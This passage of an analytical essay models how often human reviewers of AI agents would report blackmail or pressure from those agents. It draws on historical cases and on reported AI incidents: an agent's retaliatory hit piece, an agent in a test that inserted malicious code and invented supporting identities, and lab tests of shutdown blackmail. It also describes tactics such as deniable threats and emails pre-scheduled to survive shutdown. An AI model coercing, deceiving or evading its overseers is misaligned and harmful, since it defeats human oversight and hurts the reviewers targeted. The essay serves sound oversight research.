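Election officials are the closest match to AI overseers. They are threatened because they make decisions that other people want to influence, and they work for a public body with a clear interest in hearing about the threats. Many also had a relationship with the police before any threat, so they knew whom to call. In the Brennan Center's 2024 survey, 52 per cent had exchanged contact details with law enforcement since the 2020 election, and 33 per cent had developed a plan with them for responding to incidents.

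Like Hive's victims, though, the engineer can't report the threat without exposing her own mistake. She has to tell the security team about the skipped checks that gave the agent its leverage, whereas an official who reports a threat of violence usually has nothing to be ashamed of. A company that reports a ransomware attack likewise draws attention to its own poor security and may end up in court over it. Mexican extortion victims resemble overseers least, since most have no employer with a stake in the matter and little hope that a report will achieve anything. Their rate shows how low s can go under those conditions.

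For a blackmailed overseer, a reporting rate somewhere between Hive's 20 per cent and the election officials' 60 per cent seems a reasonable guess, but it is only a guess, and neither group was chosen to represent people who supervise AI systems. With the earlier invented values for recognition (0.95) and belief (0.7), the probability of detection is 0.13 at the lower rate and 0.40 at the higher. If an agent threatened five reviewers who each decided independently whether to report, the company would have about a 51 per cent chance of hearing of at least one attempt at the lower rate and 92 per cent at the higher.

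The same calculation is much less reassuring for an AI reviewer, because none of these surveys measured whether an AI would report a threat. People stay silent to avoid wasting time, out of distrust, or for fear of a lawsuit, and there is no obvious reason why an AI reviewer would report threats at a similar rate.

### Silence is not compliance

A person who doesn't report a threat hasn't necessarily given in to it. One hospital can restore its files from backups without paying Hive or calling the police, while another can pay the ransom and report the attack the same day. Hive took more than $100 million in ransom payments, so many of its victims paid, but we can't tell from Wray's 20 per cent whether those who paid were the ones who didn't report.

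In Mexico, many of the business owners who don't report extortion have probably refused the demand. La Razón reports that about nine in ten of the 787,000 extortions that businesses suffered in 2025 happened by telephone. A shop owner who recognizes the script and hangs up may think the call too trivial to report. The election officials' figures also don't show who complied, and the 45 per cent who didn't go to the police in 2024 may have carried on as before.

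A reporting rate can only set limits on how many people comply in silence. Let c be the share of targets who give in, whether or not they report, and let s be the share who report. The share who give in without reporting is at least c − s (or zero, if s is larger than c) and at most the smaller of c and 1 − s. For example, suppose 30 per cent of reviewers give in to an agent's threats and 20 per cent report them. The share who comply in silence is 10 per cent if everyone who reported also gave in, and 30 per cent if everyone who reported refused.

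Raising the reporting rate to 60 per cent reduces the lower limit to zero but doesn't change the upper limit, because all of the additional reports could come from reviewers who would have rejected the change anyway. So a company whose reporting rate has tripled can't conclude that fewer bad changes are getting through.

To learn how often reviewers who know they were threatened report it, a company would have to ask them two questions and compare each person's answers. One could be modeled on a question from INEGI, Mexico's statistics agency, which asks extortion victims whether they handed over all, part or none of what was demanded. The company could ask reviewers the same about their approvals, and then ask whether they told anyone in a position to act.

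## Why do people who know they were threatened stay silent?

Staying silent can be the least harmful choice for someone in the engineer's position, even if she is honest and knows exactly what the agent is doing. She can approve the change and tell nobody, reject it and tell nobody, or reject it and report the threat. An invented example shows how she might compare these options.

### The price of reporting

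Suppose it would cost the engineer 100 if her manager saw the log. To get help, she first has to tell the security team about the skipped checks, which costs her 30 in embarrassment and lost trust. Even then there is a 0.5 chance that the agent carries out its threat. Writing k for the cost of confiding, p for the chance that the threat is carried out after a report, and L for the cost of exposure, reporting costs her

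$$k + pL = 30 + 0.5 \times 100 = 80$$

If she rejects the change without telling anyone, the log has a 0.7 chance of reaching her manager, so her expected loss is 70. Approving the change carries a loss of 60, which covers both the bad decision and the later demands she expects. She therefore approves it and says nothing.

Suppose the loss from confiding is only 5, because the security team is known to be discreet and lenient. Suppose also that the team can cut off the agent fast enough to lower p to 0.3. The loss from reporting is then 35, which makes it easily the best choice. The table also shows what happens if only one of the two numbers changes.

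| Cost of confiding | Chance of exposure after a report | Approve silently | Reject silently | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | **60** | 70 | 80 |
| 30 | 0.3 | **60** | 70 | **60** |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | **55** |
| 5 | 0.3 | 60 | 70 | **35** |

The sum arguably counts some of the harm twice, since part of the damage from exposure has already happened once the security team knows. If a leak could then add only the remaining 70, the expected harm from reporting would be 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65, still slightly more than the harm from giving in.

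The example also shows when reporting beats silent refusal. With q for the chance of exposure if she refuses silently, she does better by reporting only if

$$k < (q - p)L$$

She will ask for help only if it reduces her expected loss by more than asking adds to it. At first it doesn't, because the security team's help would reduce her expected loss by 20 and asking would add 30.

### Shame, retaliation and futility

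Shame raises k. The engineer may feel it even in front of someone who would never discipline her, so a promise of leniency wouldn't remove it. She may also be ashamed of something that wasn't wrong. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, defends laws against blackmail partly because they free people from the fear of having to pay to hide embarrassing but legal behaviour. But a victim who wants the law's help usually has to tell somebody what the blackmailer knows.

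Fear of retaliation can raise k or p. If the engineer thinks her company will hold the skipped checks against her at her next promotion, k goes up, and if she thinks the agent will punish her for talking, p goes up. A threatener can also forbid reporting, by saying it will release the log if she rejects the change *or* tells anyone. If she believes that telling someone makes exposure more likely than quietly refusing would, p is larger than q, and judging by these harms alone she shouldn't report, even if confiding did her no other harm. An AI agent could make such a threat quite credible by scheduling the email in advance, so that it would go out even if the company shut the agent down.

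Futility is the belief that a report won't change anything, which in the example means that p is about equal to q. The most common reason Mexican crime victims gave for not reporting was that it would be a waste of time. This belief may be accurate. In its *Review of the Protection of the Judiciary and the United States Attorneys* (2009), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined how the U.S. Marshals Service responded to threats against the federal judges and prosecutors it protects. Inspectors interviewed 25 who had been threatened and checked whether the Marshals had given them four basic protective measures that should follow every threat. Only one had received all four, and five had received none.

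A judge who heard about a colleague's experience would have had some reason to expect little from reporting a threat, though that doesn't prove that poor protection kept anyone quiet.

It is hard to say how much each of these motives contributes, because a victim who says reporting is a waste of time may also be ashamed.

### Why blackmail suppresses reports

Suppose the agent had instead threatened to delete the engineer's test data. Reporting this would take her a few minutes and reveal nothing she wanted to hide. The company could then back up the data, which would leave the agent with almost no leverage. The same is true of a threat to delay her project. She might still fear retaliation or expect no help, but k would be close to zero.

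A blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret. The engineer has to mention the skipped checks to get help, so reporting the threat causes some of the harm she fears. She could say only that the agent is threatening her, but the security team would want to see the message, which is her best evidence and describes the checks.

Reporting blackmail is riskier for an overseer than for many other victims. A man whose blackmailer threatens to tell his wife about an affair can go to the police, who have no particular reason to tell her. But if an engineer overseeing an AI agent has a secret about her work, the people who can stop the agent work for the company she is hiding it from.

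Unlike a threat against data, blackmail also loses its force if the engineer tells her manager about the checks herself. The agent then has nothing left to reveal to him, so she no longer needs the security team to protect her, and her loss no longer depends on p. If her manager is more forgiving because she came to him first, she might lose 50 instead of 100, which is better than the 60 she would lose by giving in. But if she expects no leniency, confessing is her worst option, because she accepts the full loss of 100 to avoid a harm that might never happen. Whether blackmail silences her therefore depends a good deal on how she thinks her manager treats people who confess.

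### Understanding a threat without being able to prove it

A deniable threat can keep people quiet even when they understand it. Suppose an agent writes to an engineer only that it "noticed some gaps in last month's checks" and hopes the review will go smoothly. She is sure this is a threat, but she can imagine showing the message to the security team and hearing that the agent was just being helpful.

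Let b be her own estimate of the chance that the team will believe her. If they do, the chance of exposure is p. If they don't, they leave the agent alone and the chance stays at q. Reporting then costs

$$k + \bigl(bp + (1-b)q\bigr)L$$

With the better set of numbers, where the loss from confiding is 5 and p is 0.3, the expected loss from reporting is 75 − 40b. Here b is her estimate of the chance that they will believe her. If she is sure they will, the expected loss is 35, as before. If she thinks the chance is only 0.3, it is 63, and giving in again has the smaller loss. Reporting becomes her best option only if she puts the chance above 0.375.

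So a vague threat can cancel out the improvements that made reporting worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out the risk of looking paranoid, or of making an accusation that the company decides is false. If people expect not to be believed, fewer of them report, and the institution has fewer chances to show them that they would be.

### How a first concession makes the next one harder to refuse

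If the engineer gives in, she has two secrets. She skipped the checks, and to hide that, she approved a change she thought was unsafe. The agent can threaten to reveal both.

Suppose this doubles her loss from exposure to 200 and raises her loss from confiding to 60, while p and q stay at 0.5 and 0.7. Her expected loss is now 140 if she refuses silently and 160 if she reports. Before her first concession, she would have refused any demand that meant a loss of more than 70. Now she would go along with demands that mean a loss of up to 140, so complying has doubled the agent's power over her.

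She may expect the agent to make only one demand. If so, she leaves the later ones out of her sum, and her estimate of the loss from giving in is even lower than 60.

The agent's leverage still has a limit, because the overseer will at some point stop complying if its demands grow faster than the harm she would suffer from exposure. With these numbers, though, she would quietly refuse rather than report the agent. She would come forward after a concession only if something made confessing more attractive than it is here, such as the hope of protection or mercy.

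### The case of Clayton Lonetree

Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the American embassy in Moscow in the mid-1980s, began a relationship with Violetta Seina, a Soviet woman who worked there. ADST's *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), from an archive of American diplomats' recollections, says they met at the annual Marine Corps Ball, while the courts that heard his case said they met in a subway station. The guards were under a strict ban on such relationships, so Lonetree had something to hide before anyone asked him for information.

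Seina introduced Lonetree to "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer whose real name was Aleksey Yefimov. According to ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022), written by a former CIA officer who knew Lonetree in Moscow, Yefimov first asked him to collect low-level information. After the Marine Corps moved Lonetree to the Vienna embassy in 1986, the KGB asked for a staff directory, a floor plan and photographs of people he believed to be intelligence officers. He complied, but claimed that the phone book he handed over came from the unclassified trash. The KGB paid him $1,800, and he spent $1,000 of it on a gown for Seina.

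Jan Augustin, a West German who befriended Lonetree in Vienna in the spring of 1986, testified that Lonetree had said he was "in great trouble" because a KGB agent was pressing him for information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Telling Augustin doesn't count as a report, because Augustin had no authority to act. But it suggests that Lonetree understood at least part of what was happening to him and was able to talk about it, though not to anyone who could stop it.

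On 14 December 1986, at an embassy Christmas party, Lonetree approached an American intelligence officer and confessed to spying. An unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that nobody had known about it until then, though the newspaper couldn't confirm this. In *United States v. Lonetree*, the 1990 decision on Lonetree's first appeal, Byrne concluded that he came forward only when the Soviets' demands had left him with fewer options. They wanted more information and wanted him to go to Moscow for further training.

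This resembles the point in the example where the demands grow faster than the leverage. Lonetree's confession also shows that a reporting rate doesn't measure the harm done before someone reports. He would count as someone who reported, but he had already identified covert American agents to the KGB.

Confiding did Lonetree great harm. Over the next ten days he met repeatedly with a second intelligence officer, who had assured him that the information would stay confidential, and described his dealings with the KGB in growing detail. The intelligence officers then passed the information to naval investigators and testified about it at his trial. On a further appeal, Sentelle accepted in *United States v. Lonetree* that the officer had made the promise, but held that the court-martial could still use the confession because the intelligence officers were neither Lonetree's superiors nor acting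 as law enforcement. The court-martial had sentenced him to 30 years. The authorities cut this to 25 in return for his cooperation and later reduced it further, and he left prison in 1996 after about nine years.

According to a ClearanceJobs article, his confession also immediately led officials to believe that he and other Marines had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The article considers this unlikely.

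Lonetree was sentenced for the serious crimes he had committed, not for reporting them. But a guard in the same position a year later could have read about the case and decided to keep quiet.

Lonetree's case is better evidence of how complicity delays a report than of how a threat makes someone comply, because it isn't a clear case of coercion. He had admired the KGB for years and accepted its money, and Byrne rejected the claim that Lonetree's involvement was only an unfortunate result of his love for Seina.

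### Can professional duty overcome these motives?

One could object that overseers are professionals who know that reporting attempts to influence them is part of their job, and that their employer can train them to do it. In the original example, the engineer would report despite everything else if staying silent felt like a betrayal of her job and that feeling counted for more than 20.

The figures for judges and prosecutors give this reply some support. Most of those who answered the Inspector General's questions said they had reported every threat. The inspectors couldn't count the unreported threats, but estimated that officials had failed to report as many as 25 per cent of them to the Marshals. That implies a reporting rate of at least about 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for election officials, even though the guidance for judges and prosecutors was rather poor. Under the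 Marshals' directives, judges received the security handbook explaining how to report threats only after they had been threatened, and the prosecutors' guidance didn't require them to report every threat to the Marshals. Better training might have raised the rate further.

However, a judge who reports a threatening letter usually has nothing to confess. Training and status seem to offer less protection when reporting would mean revealing a secret. Lonetree's superiors thought so highly of him that they chose him to help guard the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. William Brown, the diplomat whom the Secretary of State asked to review the scandal, recalled in his ADST interview that communist security services had blackmailed and recruited quite a few Americans over the years, and that those "lured" included fairly senior diplomats and, in some cases, ambassadors. His recollection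 shows that neither rank nor experience guarantees a report, but it can't be used to estimate how often people fail to report, because diplomats who immediately reported an approach would be less likely to be among the cases he remembered.

A duty to report can even discourage people who have already waited too long. One of Lonetree's offences was failing to report his contacts with Soviet citizens, so when he wanted to come forward, he had to confess to his silence as well. Suppose the engineer's company requires her to report any threat within 24 hours. The rule gives her another reason to speak on the first day, but by the third day she has broken it, and if she reports the agent she must also admit that she reported it late.

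People often delay reporting threats even when they have nothing to hide. When judges and prosecutors reported threats, they waited at least two days about a quarter of the time, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. An engineer worried about her log could easily wait longer, and if she missed a strict deadline, she might never report the threat.

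## What has happened when AI agents pressured people who review their work?

The evidence on reporting so far has come from people threatened by other people. In 2026, AI agents twice pressured real people who were reviewing code. In February, an agent attacked a programmer's reputation after he rejected its work. In July, another agent invented people to vouch for malicious code. Neither agent got its code accepted. Because neither sent the kind of threat that the engineer received, the two cases provide limited evidence about coercion.

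### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, so he was in much the same position as the engineer. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI tools had been sending the project a surge of poor code, so the maintainers required a human who understood the change to stand behind any new code. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software for running autonomous agents on a personal computer, submitted a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. No such person stood behind the change, and Shambaugh closed the submission as a matter of routine.

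Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted on 12 February that the agent had replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and claimed that he had rejected the code because he feared competition. Some of the details were false. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned from the dispute, including that blog posts create a permanent record of bad behaviour.

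Shambaugh already knew that an AI agent had written the post. He spent hours that day writing his own account, in which he said an AI had tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. He thought a person who found the agent's post would probably ask him about it or look up the original discussion. He was less sure about an AI system screening his next job application.

The agent apologized but kept submitting changes to other projects. In the second part of his account, Shambaugh reports that the maintainers later decided the speed gain from the change it had pushed for was too fragile to be worth the effort, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a human either.

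After he went public, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology magazine Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

Shambaugh also had no obvious place to send a report. He said that no company could have switched the agent off, and that in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was running on. He could only ask publicly for the owner to come forward. The news site The Decoder reported that the owner did so anonymously in mid-February, called the project a "social experiment" and apologized. By going public, Shambaugh reached someone who could act, but only because the owner chose to respond.

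The owner also said that he hadn't ordered the attack or read the post before it was published. That may be true, but he would have good reason to say so even if he had ordered it. In the third part of his account, Shambaugh used the agent's public activity to show that it had worked around the clock for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. But he accepted that the owner might have started the session with instructions to retaliate against anyone who got in the way.

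### Punishment after a refusal

On Nozick's account, the agent didn't coerce Shambaugh, and it's doubtful that it tried to. A threat has to reach its target before the decision it is meant to change. Shambaugh closed the request without any warning of what would follow, so the post was a punishment for a decision he had already made.

But Shambaugh could have reopened the request, and he believed that the agent was trying to shame him into doing so. If he was right, the post put pressure on a second decision, whether to reopen the request. That pressure would be a threat in Nozick's sense only if the agent had tied a further consequence to his answer, for example by offering to delete the post if he accepted the code. The passages he quotes contain no such offer. An open attempt to shame someone is closer to the guilt trips that some philosophers count as manipulation.

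The attack may matter more for other maintainers. Until February 2026, few maintainers would have had reason to fear an AI agent they had turned away. Now they have read about one that retaliated, which on Anderson's account could make another agent's bluff more effective. Some may hesitate before closing the next agent's request, even if that agent is polite. On the enforcement approach, they could be coerced without receiving any message, though this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

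Shambaugh's situation also made it unusually easy to speak out. The agent in the engineer's case has power over her as long as it withholds the log. MJ Rathbun published everything at once, so the harm was done before Shambaugh had to decide whether to speak, and staying silent could not have prevented it. He also had nothing to confess. The agent had accused him of rejecting its code because it came from an AI, and he could answer by pointing to a public policy. In terms of the earlier calculation, he had almost nothing to lose by confiding.

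"What if I actually did have dirt on me that an AI could leverage?" he asked. He wondered how many people would pay to keep an affair secret or to prevent a false accusation. The false accusation is a harder case than the earlier examples. The target has no misdeed to admit, so reporting should be easy, but she has to persuade people that the accusation is false, perhaps despite a convincing fake photograph. She may decide that paying is safer than risking that they won't believe her.

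Shambaugh called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He had experimented with coding agents on his own machine and followed the spread of OpenClaw. He had also removed his personal information from the databases of companies that sell it, and he had time to write a long reply the same day. He knew enough about such agents to see that the tirade didn't come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. Someone without that knowledge could have understood the post and still misjudged the danger. Shambaugh expected that the next thousand targets wouldn't be ready, and that the same attack would already work on "the right person".

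### Invented colleagues

The second case began as a test in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that examines advanced AI models, measured how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

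In the most serious run, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted a change containing hidden malicious code to a real open-source project, which it seems to have wrongly believed was connected to its task. It then created false identities and used them to press for approval, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but Reuters (2026) found that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, had raised the alarm. Demir had applied for more than 20 internships without getting one, and was contributing to open-source projects to improve his chances. He had no authority over this project. When he warned on its public page that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, and a second user, whom the agent had also invented, said the code was fine.

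Demir told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." A false accusation would have looked bad on the record he was trying to build for employers. He asked Claude, a chatbot made by the same company as the agent's model, to check his suspicion, and then stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the change.

This was mostly deception. As far as the published accounts show, the agent didn't threaten Demir or the maintainer with anything if they refused. It did apply pressure of a kind, because it is uncomfortable when two apparently competent people say in public that you are wrong. Demir almost certainly noticed that two people disagreed with him, but he couldn't see that the same agent was writing for both of them.

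He realized that someone was lying to him, but he thought the liar was a person because he didn't think an AI was capable of lying to real developers. If other reviewers share this assumption, they may also attribute an AI agent's threats to a human.

Demir could also examine the code himself instead of deciding whom to trust about it, an advantage that a threatened person usually lacks. The engineer can't inspect anything that would tell her whether the agent will send the log to her manager. She can find out only by refusing and waiting.

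It isn't clear that the agent was trying to influence people, as Nozick's first condition requires. AISI's technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. AISI says the evidence it has analysed so far is mixed. Whether the model recognized this makes no practical difference to Demir and the maintainer, since the code would have done the same damage either way, but it matters a good deal for predicting how often agents will behave like this outside a test.

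The test conditions make such predictions even harder. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the limits set for it, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, so 10 runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents in ordinary use deceive their reviewers.

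### Who found out, and how

Two organizations needed to know about the July attack, and they found out in different ways. The open-source project learned of it through Demir, who recognized the malicious code and told someone who could reject it. That person believed him. All three steps counted in the detection probability occurred, but Demir was a bystander, and bystanders have less to lose than the person under pressure.

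None of this alerted AISI, which was running the agent. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and within about an hour it had stopped all the runs. The agent was still active when Demir's warning appeared on a public page, as its reply to the warning shows. But nobody reading that page could have known that the account belonged to a British government test. Demir was shocked when AISI contacted him afterwards.

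So a report can protect the project and still leave the agent free to target another project. The engineer is better off because the company that hears her complaint also controls the agent. Open-source maintainers often review code from strangers, and if a stranger's agent threatens a maintainer, she may have nobody to tell who can switch it off. She can ask the website that hosts the code to suspend the agent's account, as GitHub suspended the invented users' accounts in July, but the agent's operator may never hear about it.

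AISI was also fairly lucky to catch the agent, because its general network security monitoring detected the agent's traffic rather than its treatment of people. If the agent had put the same pressure on the maintainer over an ordinary connection, the monitoring might not have raised an alarm. AISI says that a system built to watch the agents as they worked could have flagged or blocked their behaviour sooner.

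### Cases that leave no trace

The targets held firm in both cases. This doesn't show that people can cope with this sort of pressure, because we hear mainly about those who resisted, and a target who gives in and says nothing leaves no case to study.

Suppose agents threaten 100 reviewers, of whom 60 refuse and 40 give in. Half of those who refuse report the threat. Those who give in also have to hide that they did so, and only one in twenty of them reports it. The public then hears of 30 refusals and 2 concessions, so about 94 per cent of reviewers appear to resist, when only 60 per cent did.

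In general, let c be the share of targets who give in. Let s₁ be the reporting rate among those who refuse and s₂ the rate among those who give in. The share of refusals among the known cases is then

$$\frac{(1-c)\,s_1}{(1-c)\,s_1 + c\,s_2}$$

This equals the true share, 1 − c, only if both groups report at the same rate or every target responds the same way. With the invented reporting rates above, the chance that the first two known cases would both be refusals is 88 per cent if 40 per cent of targets give in, and still 51 per cent if 80 per cent do. Two refusals are therefore almost no help in judging whether most reviewers resist or give in.

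Shambaugh's case could easily have left a different record. If the agent had written to him privately, mentioned something true and embarrassing, and asked him to look at the code again, and he had then accepted it, the public record would have shown only a maintainer who closed a change and later reconsidered. That happens in open-source projects all the time.

Refusals that reviewers never report are also missing from the record. A maintainer who receives a nasty private message from an agent may delete it and keep working. The known cases therefore probably understate how often agents pressure reviewers and overstate how often reviewers resist.

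The AISI case is less open to this objection. AISI's own monitoring found the incident, so it would probably have come to light even if the maintainer had accepted the code. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. Like the FBI's count of Hive's victims, this review didn't depend on anyone's report, so it could find attempts that worked as well as those that failed.

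*UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, reports that the agent also contacted people privately and that AISI could not establish whether they had opened the messages. In these records, someone who read a message, felt uneasy and told nobody would look the same as someone who never saw it.

### Tests that count threats

Laboratory tests avoid part of the selection problem, because the researchers see every message the model writes. The best known are Anthropic's from 2025, in which AI models faced being shut down. As Shambaugh describes them, the models tried to prevent it by threatening to reveal extramarital affairs, among other things. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. People brought these tests up after the attack on Shambaugh, but the models in the tests made threats to change a decision about themselves, which is coercion in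 the ordinary sense, whereas Shambaugh's agent retaliated after the decision.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar counts for newer models that were instructed to coerce another AI system reviewing their proposals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every review, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221 runs across all the study's settings. Because the models were told to coerce, these figures measure willingness to threaten on request and can't be compared directly with tests in which a model comes up with blackmail by itself.

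In both kinds of test, the researchers counted the threats that models made against fictional characters and did not measure how real people respond. Even if a model made threats in every run, that would not show whether a real manager would recognize a threat, whom she would tell, or whether they would believe her. Unlike the characters, she might stay silent to protect her career or because she was ashamed to tell the security team. To find out, researchers would have to make people believe that an AI system was threatening them, which is difficult to do without frightening them.

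The number of threats affects what an institution can learn from reports. Suppose a company's reviewers check 1,000 changes and the detection probability is 0.13, the lower of the two earlier estimates for blackmailed overseers. If the agents make a threat in 5 per cent of reviews, the company can expect to hear of six or seven of the 50 threats. If a better model makes only one threat in 1,000 reviews, there is an 87 per cent chance that the company never hears of it. The company is far better off with the second model, but it may conclude from the lack of complaints that its agents never threaten anyone.

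AI reviewers may be more forthcoming than people, since those tested by Smith and colleagues named the threat in 80 per cent of the refusals that followed one. They never gave a threat as their reason for approving, though the approvals may have been due to other arguments made alongside the threats. Naming a threat in a refusal is good evidence that the reviewer recognized it, but the refusal becomes a report only when someone who can stop the agent reads it. A company that uses AI reviewers to save its staff time may not have anyone reading their refusals. An approval that mentions only technical reasons is harder to interpret, because the reviewer could have written the same words whether it approved because of the arguments or the threat.

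## Are reports and distress signals believed and acted on?

After the engineer reports the threat, her company still has to believe her. The chance that it does, b, is probably the hardest of the three factors to measure, because an institution that wrongly dismisses a report may never learn it was true. In one case from the Second World War, the truth did become known.

### Captured agents whose signals London ignored

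Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into occupied Europe to organize sabotage and resistance. Its radio operators marked each message with a security check, a deliberate error known only to them and London. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, SOE told a Dutch operator, Huub Lauwers, that if the Germans caught him he could eventually agree to transmit for them, as long as he left out the check. London would then know he was under duress.

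The Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942. His security check was a misspelling at every 16th letter, but he told them it was typing "stip" or "step" instead of "stop". He first sent three messages he had encoded before his arrest, which still contained the real check. On 19 March he sent his first message under German direction and left the real check out.

MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received SOE's radio traffic at the time, noticed the omission and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, attributed the omission to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference. SOE postponed sending its next agent but dropped him on the night of 27 March, and the Germans were waiting.

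A second captured operator, Han Jordaan, also left out his security check. SOE told him to teach another operator how to use the check and not to forget his own, which left him little choice but to reveal it to the Germans. Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, found a similar reply in SOE's released files: "You ought to use your security checks." Lauwers later said that he had also included the word "caught" in his transmissions, though the evidence for this is his own account.

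By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London in an operation they called the Englandspiel, or England game. Lashmar and Staerck report that SOE had sent 56 agents by October 1943, and that the Germans met 43 on arrival. Only eight of the 56 survived, and eleven British aircraft were lost. Other counts differ slightly. Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of the memoir by Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, gives 54 agents captured and 47 executed.

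In August 1943 two of the prisoners escaped, and they later told the British in person what had happened. But Giskes had sent London a false message saying they had changed sides, so the British locked them up in Brixton Prison in case they were double agents. Their warning still had some effect, since London's messages to Giskes became uniformly dull after the escape.

### Why London carried on

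Some of the reasons were technical. The agents' transmitters were weak, so many messages arrived garbled, and a check that depended on a single letter was easy to lose. TracesOfWar explains that SOE also thought the checks were a poor means of identification and judged messages mainly by their content. But Giskes wrote that content, and he also planted newspaper stories about invented exploits and blew up a barge full of junk in Rotterdam so that London would hear of his "results" from other sources.

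M. R. D. Foot, who wrote a history of SOE in the Low Countries from the surviving official papers, puts more weight on people. According to *Mission not accomplished*, Judd's (2002) review of the book, Foot blames an unwillingness to believe the worst, poor training, and growing pressure on ill-equipped staff to deliver results. Foot rejects the theory that the British knowingly sacrificed the agents as part of a deception. Van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would speak of tunnel vision rather than stupidity, and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans had taken over their radios.

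SOE also investigated each missing check separately and never looked at them together over time. Blizard's explanations were reasonable for a single message, but they did not fit the series well. Lauwers had sent 17 messages before his capture, all with the correct check. If nerves and static had made him lose the check in one message out of five, the chance of all 17 being correct would have been 0.8¹⁷, or about 2 per cent.

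Suppose instead that a free operator's check was missing from one message in 20, that a captured operator always left it out, and that London started with a 5 per cent probability of capture. The first missing check would have raised this to about 51 per cent and the second to about 95 per cent. The second figure assumes that the errors were independent, but a damaged transmitter could have caused both. Even so, 51 per cent is a good reason to find out more before sending another agent. SOE's own post-mortem criticized a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

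MI6 was more careful with its own agents. When the Germans made one of them, Willem van der Reyden, transmit without his security check, MI6 broke off contact. The same signal had failed with the other service, so whether a report is believed and acted on depends a good deal on who receives it.

A company could give its reviewers a similar signal, such as a phrase they include in every approval unless they are being threatened. It would need to decide in advance what happens when the phrase is missing, because a busy manager will be tempted to assume the reviewer forgot it. It should also avoid asking the reviewer about the missing phrase in the review system, where the agent could read the question.

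### Alarms at cash machines

If a robber forces someone to withdraw cash, an emergency PIN would let the victim alert the police without the robber noticing, for example by entering their usual PIN backwards. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no ATM had ever offered emergency PINs, so there were no data on whether people under threat would use them.

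Banks doubted that customers would manage to enter a distress PIN during a robbery. Bank of America pointed out that some of its customers had PINs of up to 12 digits, and Wells Fargo feared that a customer might put herself in danger by stalling. FTC staff found no evidence that confirmed or refuted this risk, and knew of no careful study of how victims or robbers would behave. In a competing design, customers would press one extra key after every PIN to show whether the withdrawal was normal or under duress. This regular practice might make the step easier to remember under stress, but neither system had been used.

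Banks had tried a simpler device, an alarm button on the ATM. In the early 1990s Wells Fargo installed buttons on several ATMs in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. The buttons set off 500 alarms in less than six months, all of them false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. In Sharon Hill, a small borough in Pennsylvania, most people who pressed the button thought it would call customer service. The manufacturer later made the button work only after a customer had inserted a card, and claimed that this greatly reduced false alarms.

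Because real threats are rare, false alarms can outnumber real duress signals even if every victim uses the signal, and this makes the security team less likely to believe and act on any of them. Suppose reviewers make 10,000 decisions, ten of them under threat, and give the signal in eight of those ten. If they also give it by mistake in 1 per cent of the other decisions, the security team receives about 108 signals, only eight of them real. After investigating 50 false alarms, the team may well stop checking new signals.

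The effort needed to check an alarm matters as much as the error rate. Each alarm in Oakland could send a police car across the city, whereas a security team might need ten minutes to read the agent's recent messages. FTC staff doubted that the police would usually arrive in time to catch a robber, since they responded to only about a quarter of reported robberies within five minutes. A security team can respond more slowly because a company can often reverse a bad change the next morning, though by then the agent may have sent the engineer's log to her manager.

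### When believing the report is expensive

If the engineer is telling the truth, her company may have to switch off an agent on which several teams depend. Let π be the probability that her report is true, C the cost of stopping the agent needlessly and H the harm from leaving a coercive agent running. Stopping it is worthwhile if

$$\pi > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If stopping the agent would cost $400,000 and leaving it running would do $100,000 of harm, the company should stop it only if π is above 80 per cent. If suspending the agent's access to one project would prevent the same harm for $10,000, π would need to be only about 9 per cent. A high cost justifies demanding more evidence before acting, but it doesn't make the report less likely to be true. Managers under pressure to deliver may confuse the two, as SOE perhaps did.

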